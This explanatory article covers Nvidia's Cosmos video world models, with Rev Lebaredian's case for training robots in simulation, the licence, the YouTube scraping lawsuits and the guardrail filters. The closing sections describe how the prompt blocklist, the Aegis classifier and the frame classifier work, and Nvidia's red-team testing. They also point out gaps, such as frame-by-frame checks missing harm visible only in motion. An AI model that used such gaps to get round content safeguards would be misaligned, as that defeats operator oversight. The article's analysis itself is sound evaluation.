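# Rev Lebaredian and Nvidia Cosmos: world foundation models and their guardrails

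## What is Nvidia Cosmos, and how does it generate video of the physical world?

Nvidia Cosmos is a family of AI models that generate video of physical scenes, such as a robot arm moving a cup or a car driving through fog. It is meant for people who build robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia, the American chip company, launched it on 6 January 2025 at CES, an electronics trade show in Las Vegas. Nvidia's launch release (2025) presented a platform with four parts: the models themselves, the tokenizers that compress video for them, a pipeline for processing video, and a set of content filters that the company calls guardrails. Developers could download the first models immediately. Nvidia listed early adopters including the robot makers 1X, Agility and Figure AI, and the ride-hailing company Uber.

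Rev Lebaredian helped make the case for Cosmos to the press. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches new AI development tools for autonomous robots and vehicles* (2025) quoted him on launch day as Nvidia's vice president of Omniverse and simulation. According to his biography on Nvidia's blog, he worked in film effects at Warner Brothers Digital and Disney Dream Quest Images and founded his own company, Steamboat Software, before joining Nvidia in 2002. He leads the teams behind Omniverse, Nvidia's platform for building 3D virtual worlds. His argument for Cosmos starts from the cost and danger of gathering data with real machines.

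Those machines run what Nvidia calls physical AI, which senses and acts in the physical world. The policy is the part of the software that chooses actions based on sensor data. To train a policy, developers need recordings in which observations alternate with actions. Such recordings are scarce, partly because an untrained robot that tries things out can damage itself and its surroundings. One way around the shortage is synthetic data, which a computer generates. It can come from a physics simulator, which computes motion and contact from written equations, or from a world model, which learns from examples to predict what an environment will do next, given its past and sometimes an action.

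Nvidia's launch paper, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), puts the definition of a world model in one line:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \mathcal{W}(x_{0:t},\, c_t)$$

Here $x_{0:t}$ is the video observed from time 0 to time $t$, and $c_t$ is a disturbance to the world at time $t$, such as a robot's action or a sentence describing an event. $\mathcal{W}$ is the model, and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is its prediction of the next observation. "World foundation model" is Nvidia's name for a large, general $\mathcal{W}$ that developers adapt to their own robot or vehicle. In a podcast that Nvidia (2025) published the day after the launch, its vice president of research, Ming-Yu Liu, said that a world model uses technology related to that of an ordinary video generator but has the narrower job of predicting the future from a current observation and the intentions of the actors in the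 scene.

### From raw footage to training clips

Nvidia began with about 20 million hours of video, some of it proprietary and some from the open internet. Natural scenes in motion were the largest category, at 20%. Hand motion and object manipulation made up 16%, spatial navigation another 16%, and driving 11%.

Edited video is poor material for teaching a model physics. A film may jump from a kitchen in New York to lions on a savanna, and the model could learn that the physical world works this way. The pipeline in the launch paper therefore starts by splitting videos into shots. A neural network, TransNetV2, estimates the probability of a shot change at each frame, and the pipeline cuts the video where a change is likely. It discards shots shorter than two seconds and divides those longer than sixty.

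The pipeline then applied several filters. One removed clips that were static or shot with a shaky hand-held camera, another dropped the bottom 15% by visual quality, and a third rejected clips with text added in editing. A classifier then excluded whole types of video, including animation, video game footage and abstract patterns, and shifted the balance towards people handling objects and away from landscapes. Nvidia captioned the clips with a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. The model received eight evenly spaced frames from each clip and wrote descriptions that averaged 97 words. Finally, the pipeline grouped the clips into 10,000 clusters by similarity and deleted near-duplicates within each, which removed about 30% of the data.

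About 100 million clips remained for the main training and about 10 million for later refinement. Nvidia's researchers wrote that curation still needed a step to remove physically implausible videos.

### Compressing video into tokens

All the Cosmos models are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, and the computation needed for its central operation grows with the square of the sequence's length, so compression matters a great deal. The Cosmos tokenizer has an encoder that turns video into a small grid of tokens and a decoder that turns the grid back into video. Nvidia trained the two together to make the output match the input as closely as possible. The tokens for any moment depend only on that moment and earlier ones, which suits a robot because it can't see future frames.

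Cosmos uses two kinds of token. A continuous token is a list of 16 numbers, and the continuous tokenizer that Nvidia chose for its models compresses video by a factor of 8 in each of time, height and width. A discrete token is a single integer from a vocabulary of 64,000, and the discrete tokenizer compresses more, by a factor of 8 in time and 16 in each of height and width.

For example, a clip of 121 frames, about five seconds, at 1280 × 704 pixels contains 327 million colour values. The continuous tokenizer gives the first frame its own time step and compresses the other 120 frames into 15 more, for a total of 16. It also reduces the width from 1280 to 160 and the height from 704 to 88. The resulting grid has 16 × 160 × 88 = 225,280 positions with 16 numbers each, or 3.6 million numbers, a reduction of about 91 times. The diffusion model then merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring positions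 into one, which leaves 16 × 80 × 44 = 56,320 tokens.

Nvidia said in its launch post that it trained the Cosmos models on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of data. Twenty million hours is 72 billion seconds, so those figures imply 125,000 tokens per second of video. The clip above comes to about 11,000 tokens per second, or about 45,000 before the merging step.

Thompson (2025), in *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*, found assumptions that do fit the advertised 9,000 trillion tokens. If all 20 million hours of raw footage ran at 1080p and 30 frames per second, and the tokenizer compressed by 8 in each direction with no merging, the total would be about 8,750 trillion. But the filtered set of a hundred million clips, each at most sixty seconds long, cannot exceed 1.7 million hours, about 8% of the original collection. Thompson assumed an average of thirty seconds per clip and arrived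 at roughly 400 trillion tokens for this set. Even that is high, since the diffusion models trained at 1280 × 704 or below. Training can use a clip more than once, but on Thompson's estimate it would take more than twenty passes to reach 9,000 trillion. That figure is almost certainly the token count of the unfiltered collection. An Nvidia developer page adds to the confusion by describing the tokens as "including" the 20 million hours, as though the video were only a part of them.

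### Two ways of generating video

The first release contained two families of models, with individual models ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Nvidia trained them on 10,000 of its H100 processors over three months.

The diffusion models learn to remove noise. In training, the computer takes a compressed clip, adds random noise to it and has the network estimate the clean original. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* gives the error to be minimised as

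$$\mathcal{L}(D_\theta,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,n}\left[\lVert D_\theta(x_0+n;\,\sigma)-x_0\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean clip (or a still image, since Nvidia trained on both), and $n$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each entry. The network $D_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, receives both the noisy clip and the noise level. The double bars with the exponent add up the squared differences between the estimate and the original. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many clips and draws of noise. The full training objective combines this error over a range of noise levels.

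The model generates a video by starting from pure noise and removing it in repeated steps, working on all the frames together. The text prompt steers every step through layers that connect the video tokens to an encoded version of the prompt. The decoder then turns the finished tokens into pixels. Nvidia first trained these models to make video from text alone, then to continue an existing video. When the models learn to continue a video, the opening frames are real, and training measures error only on the frames the model has to generate. For longer videos, the model generates one stretch at a time, starting each new stretch from the last nine frames of the one before. People type shorter prompts than the 97-word captions in the training data, so a separate language model expands the prompt before generation starts.

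The autoregressive models work as language models do, one token after another. They use the discrete tokens, and their training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{NLL}=-\sum_i \log P(v_i \mid v_1,\dots,v_{i-1};\,\Theta)$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th token of the video, $v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it, $\Theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $P$ is the probability that the network gives to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6, so confident errors are expensive. At generation time the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. One given frame and 32 predicted ones at 1024 × 640 pixels take 64 × 40 × 5 = 12,800 tokens.

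Liu described the choice between autoregressive and diffusion models as a tradeoff between speed and quality. Autoregressive models run fast because engineers have put so much work into speeding up language models, while diffusion models tend to give more coherent pictures because they produce all the tokens together. Heavier compression also makes the autoregressive models' output less sharp, so Nvidia added a diffusion-based decoder to restore detail. An autoregressive version with 4 billion parameters generated video in real time at ten frames a second and 512 × 320 pixels on eight H100 processors.

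Both formulas reward agreement with recorded video, and neither has a term for mass, force or contact. The model therefore reflects physics only to the extent that the recordings show it and the network learns it.

### Fitting the general model to one machine

A general model lacks information about where a particular car's cameras are mounted or how a particular robot's arm responds to a command. Developers add this through post-training, which is further training on a smaller set of recordings from that car or robot. The launch paper gives examples for both robots and cars.

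To adapt Cosmos to a humanoid robot, Nvidia used about 200 hours of video from the cameras of EVE, a robot made by 1X, and cut it into some 12,000 episodes, each with a one-sentence instruction. The adapted model takes the current frame and an instruction, such as to fold a piece of cloth, and generates video of the robot doing it. A second version takes numerical commands instead of sentences. Its data came from Bridge, a public collection of about 20,000 episodes of a robot arm in a kitchen, where each action is a list of seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Nvidia added a small network to convert these numbers into a form the model can use. The model predicts the next frame, then repeats this with each later action in the sequence.

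The driving version needed more data, 3.6 million twenty-second clips from a vehicle platform with six cameras. The adapted model generates and processes all six views together, so a truck leaving one view can appear correctly in the next. It can also follow a path that the developer enters as 64 positions at intervals of a tenth of a second.

Nvidia presented these as samples, and developers would still have to train on their own recordings. It proposed five uses for an adapted model: testing a policy before it runs on a real machine, giving a new policy a better starting point, training a policy by trial and error, comparing possible actions before taking one, and producing synthetic data. The launch paper contains no experiments on any of them.

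### How Cosmos works with Omniverse

Omniverse, the platform that Lebaredian's teams build, produces virtual worlds through simulation instead. A developer places 3D objects in a scene, and a physics simulator computes how they move. The developer controls exactly which objects are in the scene and where they go, but somebody has to build the scene, give the objects physical properties and make the result look real.

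The last of these steps uses both products. In a second release at CES, Nvidia (2025) said that the developer composes a scene in Omniverse, renders it as images or video, and feeds the result to Cosmos with a text prompt. Cosmos then generates many photorealistic variants. For example, it can vary the lighting, surfaces and clutter in a simulated warehouse aisle, while the layout still comes from the simulator.

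### Cosmos 3

In 2025 Nvidia merged three of the models into one, Predict 2.5, which it described in *World Simulation With Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*. Predict 2.5 made videos of up to 30 seconds, and a companion model, Transfer 2.5, turned simulator output into photorealistic video. Cosmos 3 followed on 1 June 2026 and handles sound and actions as well as text, images and video.

*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a design that joins the two model families of 2025 in one network. Every layer has two sets of parameters. One set, the reasoner, handles text and images that the model has to interpret, and produces language by predicting the next token. The other, the generator, produces images, video, sound and actions by removing noise. The generator draws on the reasoner's tokens at every layer, but the reasoner receives nothing from the generator, so it can still work as an ordinary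 language model.

Actions have their own tokens, each representing the change between one video token and the next. This lets the same network predict the video to come from the video so far and the actions, or infer the actions that would explain a given video. It can also serve as a policy, generating both the future video and the actions when given neither. Since a car and a robot hand have different controls, Nvidia converts most controls into a common description of movement and rotation in space, with an extra value for the state of a gripper or the positions of the fingertips. A shared clock keeps video, sound and actions aligned even when they arrive at different rates.

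Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reported a training set of 20 trillion tokens, with nearly a billion images and 400 million videos. This isn't directly comparable with the older figure of 9,000 trillion because the tokens are different sizes and the data was probably counted at different stages. By Thompson's estimate, a token in the older figure covered 512 pixels across space and time, while a video token in Cosmos 3 covers 4,096. That explains a factor of eight in the 450-fold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from counting the Cosmos 3 data after filtering instead of before.

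Cosmos 3 comes in three sizes: Super with 64 billion parameters, Nano with 16 billion and Edge with 4 billion. Nvidia designed Edge to run on the device itself and released it after the other two, on 16 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push*, 2026).

On 5 November 2026, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced the newest Cosmos models, which are for simulations that respond to a user or a policy as they run. There are four, each with 16 billion parameters. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O’Shei, 2026) describes two of them. Sim-Transfer generates only the camera picture and leaves contact and depth to a conventional physics simulator, while Sim-Bimanual uses no simulator and predicts the coming frames directly from 59 joint values of a robot. Nvidia cut generation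 to four noise-removal steps to make the models fast enough for interactive use, and trained them on their own earlier output so that small errors would be less likely to build up from frame to frame.

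## Why does Lebaredian want robots and cars trained in generated worlds?

Lebaredian was making the case for simulation before Nvidia launched Cosmos. In TED's *How AI robots learn just like babies* (2024), the transcript of his 3 December 2024 appearance on the TED AI Show podcast, he says modern AI needs a powerful computer and a large supply of examples. Language models could take their examples from the internet, but robots need examples of how the physical world behaves, which are much harder to collect. He proposes putting the laws of physics into a computer and letting the simulation produce the examples. The simulation has to match the real world, or the robot will learn the wrong physics.

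The potential market is large by Lebaredian's figures. He put the computing industry at two to five trillion dollars a year and the industries that make and move physical things at a hundred trillion.

At that point he was describing Omniverse, where a physics simulator moves the objects. After the launch he made much the same argument for Cosmos, which learns from video instead. Some of his premises hold for both, but others hold only for a physics simulator.

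### The cost of real data

On launch day, SiliconANGLE quoted Lebaredian as saying that developers of self-driving cars have to drive millions of miles, and that filtering and labelling the recordings takes even more resources than the driving. Testing humanoid robots is expensive because a single prototype can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The same day, however, Lebaredian told Fortune that Cosmos was "absolutely game-changing" for companies with hundreds of millions of hours of data to curate (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang debuts new AI platform*). Such companies have plenty of video, but not enough of it is sorted and labelled. Cosmos's processing pipeline helps with that more directly than its world-generating models do. The data shortage is probably worse for humanoid robots than for cars, since few humanoids are at work anywhere, while a car company can record ordinary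 driving from every car it runs. Car companies mostly lack video of rare events.

Lebaredian made the argument most fully at a briefing for industry analysts, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia: Let's get physical with AI* (August 2025). He added that some data can't be collected at any price, because nobody can put enough accurate sensors into the physical world. For example, a camera can record a hand closing around a cup, but not the pressure at each fingertip.

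Developers still need real recordings, although PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* (2026) described Cosmos 3 as replacing costly real-world data collection. The process Nvidia proposed for self-driving cars at the 2025 launch begins with recordings from a fleet. Developers reconstruct the recorded scenes, then use AI to generate new scenes and traffic. Nvidia said this could turn thousands of driven miles into billions of virtual ones.

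### Practice at the speed of a computer

In an interview that Time published in January 2025, Lebaredian said that a robot in Omniverse can drive millions of hours in one real hour, and that its mistakes harm no one. On the TED AI Show he compared this kind of training to a baby throwing food to see what happens. In this method, called reinforcement learning, developers give a simulated robot a goal, such as standing up, and let it learn by trial and error over millions of attempts. Many attempts can run at the same time, so doubling the computing power doubles the amount of practice.

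Generating video takes far more computing power than simulating physics. Even the small autoregressive model that ran in real time needed eight processors, so generating a million hours of video in one hour would take eight million. Nvidia has since made its models faster, but Lebaredian's figure is for physics simulation, where developers can also skip the camera images if the robot doesn't need them to learn a task.

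### A child runs into the road

Lebaredian's main example is a child who runs in front of a self-driving car. The car's software has to recognise the child in any city, weather and light. To record this on real roads, a developer would have to send children into traffic, which Lebaredian called unethical, and even then nobody could cover every variation. One variation he gave is volcanic ash falling in Hawaii. He used the child again to explain world models in *Inside Nvidia’s quest to build AI that understands physics*, an interview the Israeli newspaper Calcalist published on 24 March 2025.

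Suppose a developer wants to know whether a car would stop in time for a child on a snowy street. A recorded drive almost certainly doesn't include a child. It provides real sensor readings and a real outcome, but only for what the driver did that day, so it can't show what would have happened if the car had braked half a second earlier.

In a physics simulator, the developer can place a child at the kerb, set the running speed and repeat the scene with the car going faster or slower. The simulator can also compute the effect of snow on braking. If the tyres brake at the limit of their grip, the stopping distance is

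$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car needs about 14 metres on dry asphalt ($\mu$ = 0.7) and about 49 metres on packed snow ($\mu$ = 0.2). A car that brakes 30 metres from the child stops in time on asphalt but not on snow. The drawback is that somebody has to build the whole scene first.

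A world model saves much of that work. Lebaredian told Calcalist that a developer can give it an image of a sunny road and ask how it would look on a snowy day. The result may look convincing, but the developer cannot set $\mu$. If the model repaints a drive recorded on dry asphalt, the car in the video still stops in 14 metres, and a developer who trusted the clip would conclude that the child was safe. If the model generates the motion as well, the car will slide the right distance only if the model has learned how cars slide from its training videos. Generated video is therefore better for testing whether the car's software detects the child than whether the car stops.

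Lebaredian also told Calcalist that a world model can keep the inputs consistent across all of a car's sensors. The driving model in Nvidia's launch paper produced six matching camera views, but no readings from lidar or radar, which many self-driving cars use.

Developers can get around some of these limits by using Omniverse to set the positions and motion and Cosmos to generate the look. On Nvidia's podcast of 17 September 2025, Nvidia researcher Yashraj Narang described software built on Omniverse, not Cosmos, as the place to train and evaluate robots.

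### Labels for generated video

To learn from an image, a neural network usually needs a label, such as a box around a child. Lebaredian said on the TED AI Show that labelling real images takes an army of people and still gives inaccurate results, while a simulator produces perfect labels automatically. He is right about physics simulators. A physics simulator has to store the position of every object to draw the picture, so it can also list which pixels belong to the child and how far away each one is. These labels are accurate for the simulated scene even if the scene doesn't resemble a real street.

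Cosmos keeps no such list of objects and represents the child only as a pattern in its tokens. The prompt can serve as a rough label for the whole clip, but it doesn't give the child's position, and the clip may not match it. To get a box, the developer has to pay people to draw one or run another AI model to find the child. Both methods bring back the errors that Lebaredian wanted to avoid. A detection model is also most likely to miss the child in fog or at dusk, the kinds of conditions that the generated data was meant to cover.

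When Cosmos repaints a simulated scene, the simulator's labels remain valid only if everything stays in place. If Cosmos adds a pedestrian, that person has no label. If it hides a child behind thick snowfall, the label marks someone no camera could see.

### How much simulation is enough?

In *Interview with Rev Lebaredian*, Rubloff asked him this question at Nvidia's GTC conference, probably in March 2025. Lebaredian replied that real driving has the same problem. A company can collect everything its fleet's sensors record and still not know which rare events it has missed. Once such an event has happened, though, developers can recreate it in a simulator and prepare their systems for the next one.

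He compared the task to testing a computer chip, which has too many possible inputs to try them all. Nvidia works with Foretellix, a company with roots in chip testing. Foretellix developed a formal language for describing driving scenarios and measuring how many of them a set of tests covers. Nvidia's simulator can then generate the scenarios the tests missed.

For the child in the road, a developer could vary five factors, such as weather, light, the child's speed, the child's starting point and the car's speed. With ten values each, they make 100,000 scenes. At twenty seconds per scene, that is about 556 hours of video, which one eight-processor machine generating in real time would finish in 23 days. Two more factors with ten values each would raise that to more than six years, or about three weeks on a hundred machines. So a developer can cover a known hazard quite thoroughly without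 the millions of hours that Lebaredian mentioned to Time, even if the video takes a lot of computing to generate.

But the count includes only the factors somebody listed. If nobody thought of volcanic ash, none of the 100,000 clips will contain any. Simulation can find any combinations of familiar factors that turn out to be dangerous in ways no one expected. It helps much less with events missing from both the developer's list and the model's training data.

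### Is the data on the internet or not?

Lebaredian has given seemingly conflicting accounts of where physical data comes from. On the TED AI Show he said that the data for learning physics "doesn't just exist on the internet". In December 2025 he told the newspaper Israel Hayom that "we don't have a digital archive of physics". Schweiger (2025), in *How Nvidia plans to teach AI to live in the real world*, also wrote, without quoting anyone, that robots need a kind of data that doesn't exist on the internet. But in the Calcalist interview, given between his TED AI Show and Israel Hayom remarks, Lebaredian named video as the main data source for world models and said that there is enough of it online to build basic physics models.

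Most of this can be reconciled. Lebaredian told Calcalist that video lacks some necessary information, and that further training can refine a basic model. He suggested that simpler simulators could supply data on the speed, position and movement of objects. Princeton's IROM Lab, which works on robot learning, describes the same gap, noting that internet video is abundant but doesn't record actions, while robot data does but is scarce. A video of someone cracking an egg shows how the shell breaks, but not how hard the fingers pressed or which commands would make a robot's fingers do the same. Online video can still help a robot. In the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, the Harvard researcher Yilun Du said that the ability to generate video, learned from internet data, helps transfer knowledge to a robot's model. The robots in that work ripped tape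 and wiped a table.

Lebaredian said on the TED AI Show, and again at the August 2025 briefing, that the only way to get all the data is to replicate the physical world in a computer. The word "only" is harder to reconcile with how Nvidia trained Cosmos. By the time of the briefing, the company had trained it mainly on recorded video, and its pipeline had even filtered out animation and video game footage.

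In the interview with Rubloff, Lebaredian calls simulation a "renewable" supply of data, whereas the internet is finite. How well that description fits also depends on the source of the physics. It fits a physics simulator fairly well, because the simulator's equations apply to scenes that nobody has filmed. A world model can generate any number of new clips of a skidding car, but what it has learned about skidding still comes from its training data.

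Researchers disagree about how well written equations can simulate the physical world. Lebaredian told Calcalist that classical simulations need enormous computing power and give only estimates. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT went further in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, saying of attempts to write physics simulators that "realistically, it just doesn't work". His claim is too strong for robotics. In *Practice Makes Precise*, an Nvidia post, Docca (2026) reported that simulation has long been used to teach robots to walk and now helps researchers teach them to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts.

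Building the scenes may be the bigger obstacle. When Rubloff asked Lebaredian which single problem in simulation he would solve, he chose turning raw sensor data into a complete 3D scene, with materials and physical properties as well as surfaces. World models may help with this too. Docca lists an Nvidia project called GRAIL that draws on world models to generate 3D objects and scenes ready for use in a simulator. The simulator still computes the physics in this arrangement.

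### Looking right and moving right

Lebaredian's argument for training robots and cars in generated worlds has consistently depended on realism, because a training world has to behave correctly as well as look good. He told Time that a robot trained in a cartoonish world won't operate well in the real one. On the TED AI Show he contrasted Omniverse with his earlier work in film, where artists add extra lights and break the laws of physics to make a scene exciting.

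That second requirement is harder for Cosmos because its training rewards resemblance to recorded video. Lebaredian was cautious about this at the launch, saying, in Goldman's paraphrase, that understanding every aspect of the real world would take a far more powerful platform. A month later, the Big Technology Podcast published an interview with him, *NVIDIA's Plan To Build AI That Understands The Real World* (2025). The episode description, written by the podcast rather than Lebaredian, makes the bolder claim that today's AI videos have "a solid understanding of the real world".

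### Openness and misuse

Neither SiliconANGLE nor Fortune quoted Lebaredian on the licence or the guardrails at the launch. Nvidia discussed them elsewhere, including in a launch post by Ming-Yu Liu. Lebaredian came closest when he told Fortune why Nvidia supplies the tools. He said the company expects to benefit if a market for robots exists and has to "seed the ecosystem" to create one, but won't build robots itself. Nvidia has an obvious interest in his argument, because his remedy for a shortage of data is more computing, which Nvidia sells. In Israel Hayom, he said more broadly that no one would own the foundational world models and that all of humanity would need to contribute to them.

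When Time asked about military uses of robots, Lebaredian said he didn't know if they worried him. He said people had created frightening technologies before and, despite their geopolitical conflicts, had reached some understanding of what is acceptable. He thought they could do so again, but he proposed no particular limit on military use. He had been more specific about safety in general on the TED AI Show, where he said a human should always be in the loop and able to turn the system off. The people who deploy a robot would have to apply that rule, because a filter on generated video can't control what the robot does afterwards.

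## What do the licence and the guardrails allow and block?

Nvidia released the first Cosmos models with a guardrail, a set of filters for prompts and generated video. Their licence required users to keep those filters working. Cosmos 3 has a different licence, which drops that requirement.

### The January 2025 licence

The full text of the Nvidia Open Model License of 6 January 2025 appears in Nvidia's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, the download page for the filters. The licence lets a company use the models commercially without paying, modify them and distribute them. The company owns its modified versions, subject to Nvidia's ownership of the original. Nvidia claims no ownership of the generated videos, but it makes users responsible for them and requires users to cover any third-party claims over their use of the models.

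Anyone who redistributes a model has to include the licence and a notice naming Nvidia. The licence also requires anyone who uses Cosmos or its output to train or improve another AI model to put the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a website, in documentation or somewhere similar. A carmaker that trained a pedestrian detector on Cosmos videos would have to give this credit even if it never distributed Cosmos.

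The two main ways a user can lose these rights are to sue anybody on the grounds that the model infringes a copyright or patent, and to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail or other technical limitation in the model. The original guardrail clause had no exception for a developer with a good reason, though Nvidia gave an email address for anyone who wanted a custom licence.

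Nvidia's licence of April 2025 still had the strict clause. Nvidia (2025) softened it in the version of 24 October 2025, which applies to Predict 2.5. Users now lose their rights only if they remove a guardrail without "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The licence doesn't define "substantially similar", so a developer who substitutes different filters takes some legal risk.

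### Open, but not open source

The Cosmos models weren't open source in the usual sense, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at CES that they would be open sourced, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Cosmos models, aims to expand physical AI, industrial reach* (2025). The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the standard definition. Its requirements include the freedom to modify the software and no discrimination against any person or field of work, according to Dolan's *For Approval* (2026), a licence submission from the Linux Foundation.

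The January 2025 licence forbade one kind of modification, weakening the guardrail, and required users to follow Nvidia's separate "Trustworthy AI" terms. Nvidia could also change the licence to comply with new laws, and users then had to accept the new version or stop using the model. These conditions had an obvious safety purpose, but the guardrail rule meant users couldn't change whatever they liked.

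Open-weight is the more accurate term for Cosmos, because developers could download the model's parameters and train them further, but couldn't examine the original training videos.

### The dispute over YouTube videos

TechCrunch's January 2025 story on the launch, which All Global News reposted as *NVIDIA World Models*, noted that Nvidia had not disclosed where its training data came from. It also cited reports and a pending lawsuit suggesting that Nvidia had used copyrighted YouTube videos without permission. A company spokesperson replied that Cosmos was "not designed to copy or infringe" protected works.

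The lawsuit followed an August 2024 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which reported that Nvidia was scraping YouTube and Netflix for a video model known internally as Cosmos. David Millette, a YouTube creator, sued later that month. 404 Media reported that he accused Nvidia of unjust enrichment and unfair competition. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Launches Class Action Lawsuit Against Nvidia for Scraping Videos* (2024) noted that he did not allege copyright infringement. Nvidia responded that anyone may learn facts and ideas from public sources. Millette dropped the case in March 2025, according to Law360's *Nvidia Faces More Allegations Of YouTube AI Scraping*.

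A second suit is still open. The owners of three YouTube channels, including H3H3 Productions, filed it on 26 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) reported. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* accuses Nvidia of bypassing YouTube's technical protections to take millions of videos for Cosmos. According to Law360, the creators also say Nvidia gave a count of 38.5 million downloaded video URLs in May 2024.

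The creators rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, but not technology that only prevents copying. Nvidia asked the court to dismiss the case in February 2026, arguing that the creators had described only protections against copying. The creators then amended their complaint, mostly on this point (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case log, *ted entmt inc v nvidia*). Nvidia answered in May that nothing controls access to the videos, because anyone with an internet connection can watch them (MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026)).

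At a hearing on 23 July 2026, the judge questioned whether the case was about copyright infringement rather than access (Miller, 2026, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*). As of early December, there were no reports of a ruling on Nvidia's request.

Judges have since allowed similar suits against other companies to go ahead, including Ted Entertainment's suit against Apple in October (MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026)). In another California case, the judge found it plausible that TikTok's owner had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections (Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). A New York judge reached a similar result in a case against the video company Runway (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). These rulings don't bind the judge in Nvidia's case or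 decide whether any company broke the law, but they make an early win for Nvidia look less likely.

Nvidia has disclosed more about its newer data. The model card for *Cosmos 3* lists 340 million samples of "YouTube Video" among its public datasets. The generator's training data includes 348 million video samples, and the four private datasets on the card add up to 8.1 million. So about 98% of the video apparently came from YouTube, which fits Lebaredian's remark that there is enough video online to build basic physics models. Nvidia describes its public datasets as "commercially permissive", but it doesn't explain on the card how it obtained the YouTube videos or whether their creators agreed. The card also doesn't show what data Nvidia used for the 2025 models.

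### One prompt through the filters

Nvidia's *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, the page for one of the 2025 models, describes what happens after a developer enters a prompt such as "a forklift carries boxes down a warehouse aisle while a worker watches".

The first filter is a keyword blocklist. Software reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "boxes" becomes "box", and compares it with a long list of explicit and objectionable words. It matches only whole words, so it doesn't reject a harmless word for containing a listed one. A single match blocks the whole prompt. The warehouse prompt has no matches, so it passes.

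A harmful prompt doesn't have to contain a listed word, so the second filter, a language model called Aegis, classifies prompts by their meaning. *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, the guardrail's entry in Nvidia's software catalogue, describes Aegis as a version of the moderation model Llama Guard that Nvidia trained further on its own safety data. Nvidia says there are 13 risk categories but names only 11: violence, sexual content, criminal planning, weapons, substance abuse, suicide, child sexual abuse material, hatred, harassment, threats and profanity. If a prompt falls into any category, the developer gets an error message instead of a video. One of Nvidia's examples of a blocked prompt is "A man wearing only socks", which contains no explicit word.

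The prompt then goes to the language model that expands short prompts. Nvidia designed that model to avoid objectionable wording, but it could still add harmful details the user never requested. According to Nvidia's *Cosmos Guardrail*, the blocklist and Aegis therefore check both the original prompt and the expanded one.

After Cosmos generates the video, a classifier checks its frames. An image model called SigLIP converts each frame into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small neural network uses those numbers to sort the frame into a safe or unsafe class. Nvidia's documentation doesn't list these classes or give a cut-off score. Because the classifier checks each frame separately, it probably can't catch something that is only apparent from the movement between frames.

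In the last stage, a detection model called RetinaFace finds faces, and the software pixelates any larger than 20 × 20 pixels. If the worker's face is 15 centimetres wide, it spans 20 pixels of a 1280-pixel-wide frame when the camera's view is 9.6 metres across at the worker's distance. The software would therefore pixelate the face of a worker near the camera but might leave one at the far end of the aisle unchanged.

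Nvidia says that blurring faces also reduces potential bias by age, gender, race and ethnicity. It can do so only partly, because clothing, build and the skin on a person's hands remain visible. Blurring is also a drawback for some developers, since a robot can't learn from a pixelated face whether a worker is looking at it.

The guardrail does not check physics. If the forklift drove straight through a steel shelf, the video could pass every filter.

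### What Nvidia tested

Nvidia tested the filters with a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail. The team produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos. Trained annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 on several types of harm and marked where any unsafe content began and ended.

The team tried plainly unsafe requests that an ordinary user might type, and adversarial prompts modelled on published attacks. It also checked whether the expansion step introduced harmful content and whether harmless prompts could produce harmful videos. Nvidia considers this last problem the hardest to test because there is no fixed method for provoking it.

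Neither the safety documentation nor the launch paper reports how often harmful videos got through in these tests or how often the filters blocked harmless ones. The number of tests is evidence of considerable effort by Nvidia, but it doesn't measure how well the filters work. On the guardrail's download page, Nvidia warns only that the filters may misjudge prompts and can classify toxic, offensive or indecent content as safe.

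### Can a developer generate a collision?

Developers of robots and cars need to see how their systems handle accidents, and an accident can look violent. A developer might want a video of a forklift hitting a shelf, or of a car hitting the child in Lebaredian's example. Aegis blocks violence, among other categories, but it isn't clear from the documentation whether an accident counts. The documentation has no example of a collision prompt and no mention of an exemption for safety testing. A scene with an injured person seems more likely to trigger the filters than one with a dented shelf, but that is a guess based on the category names.

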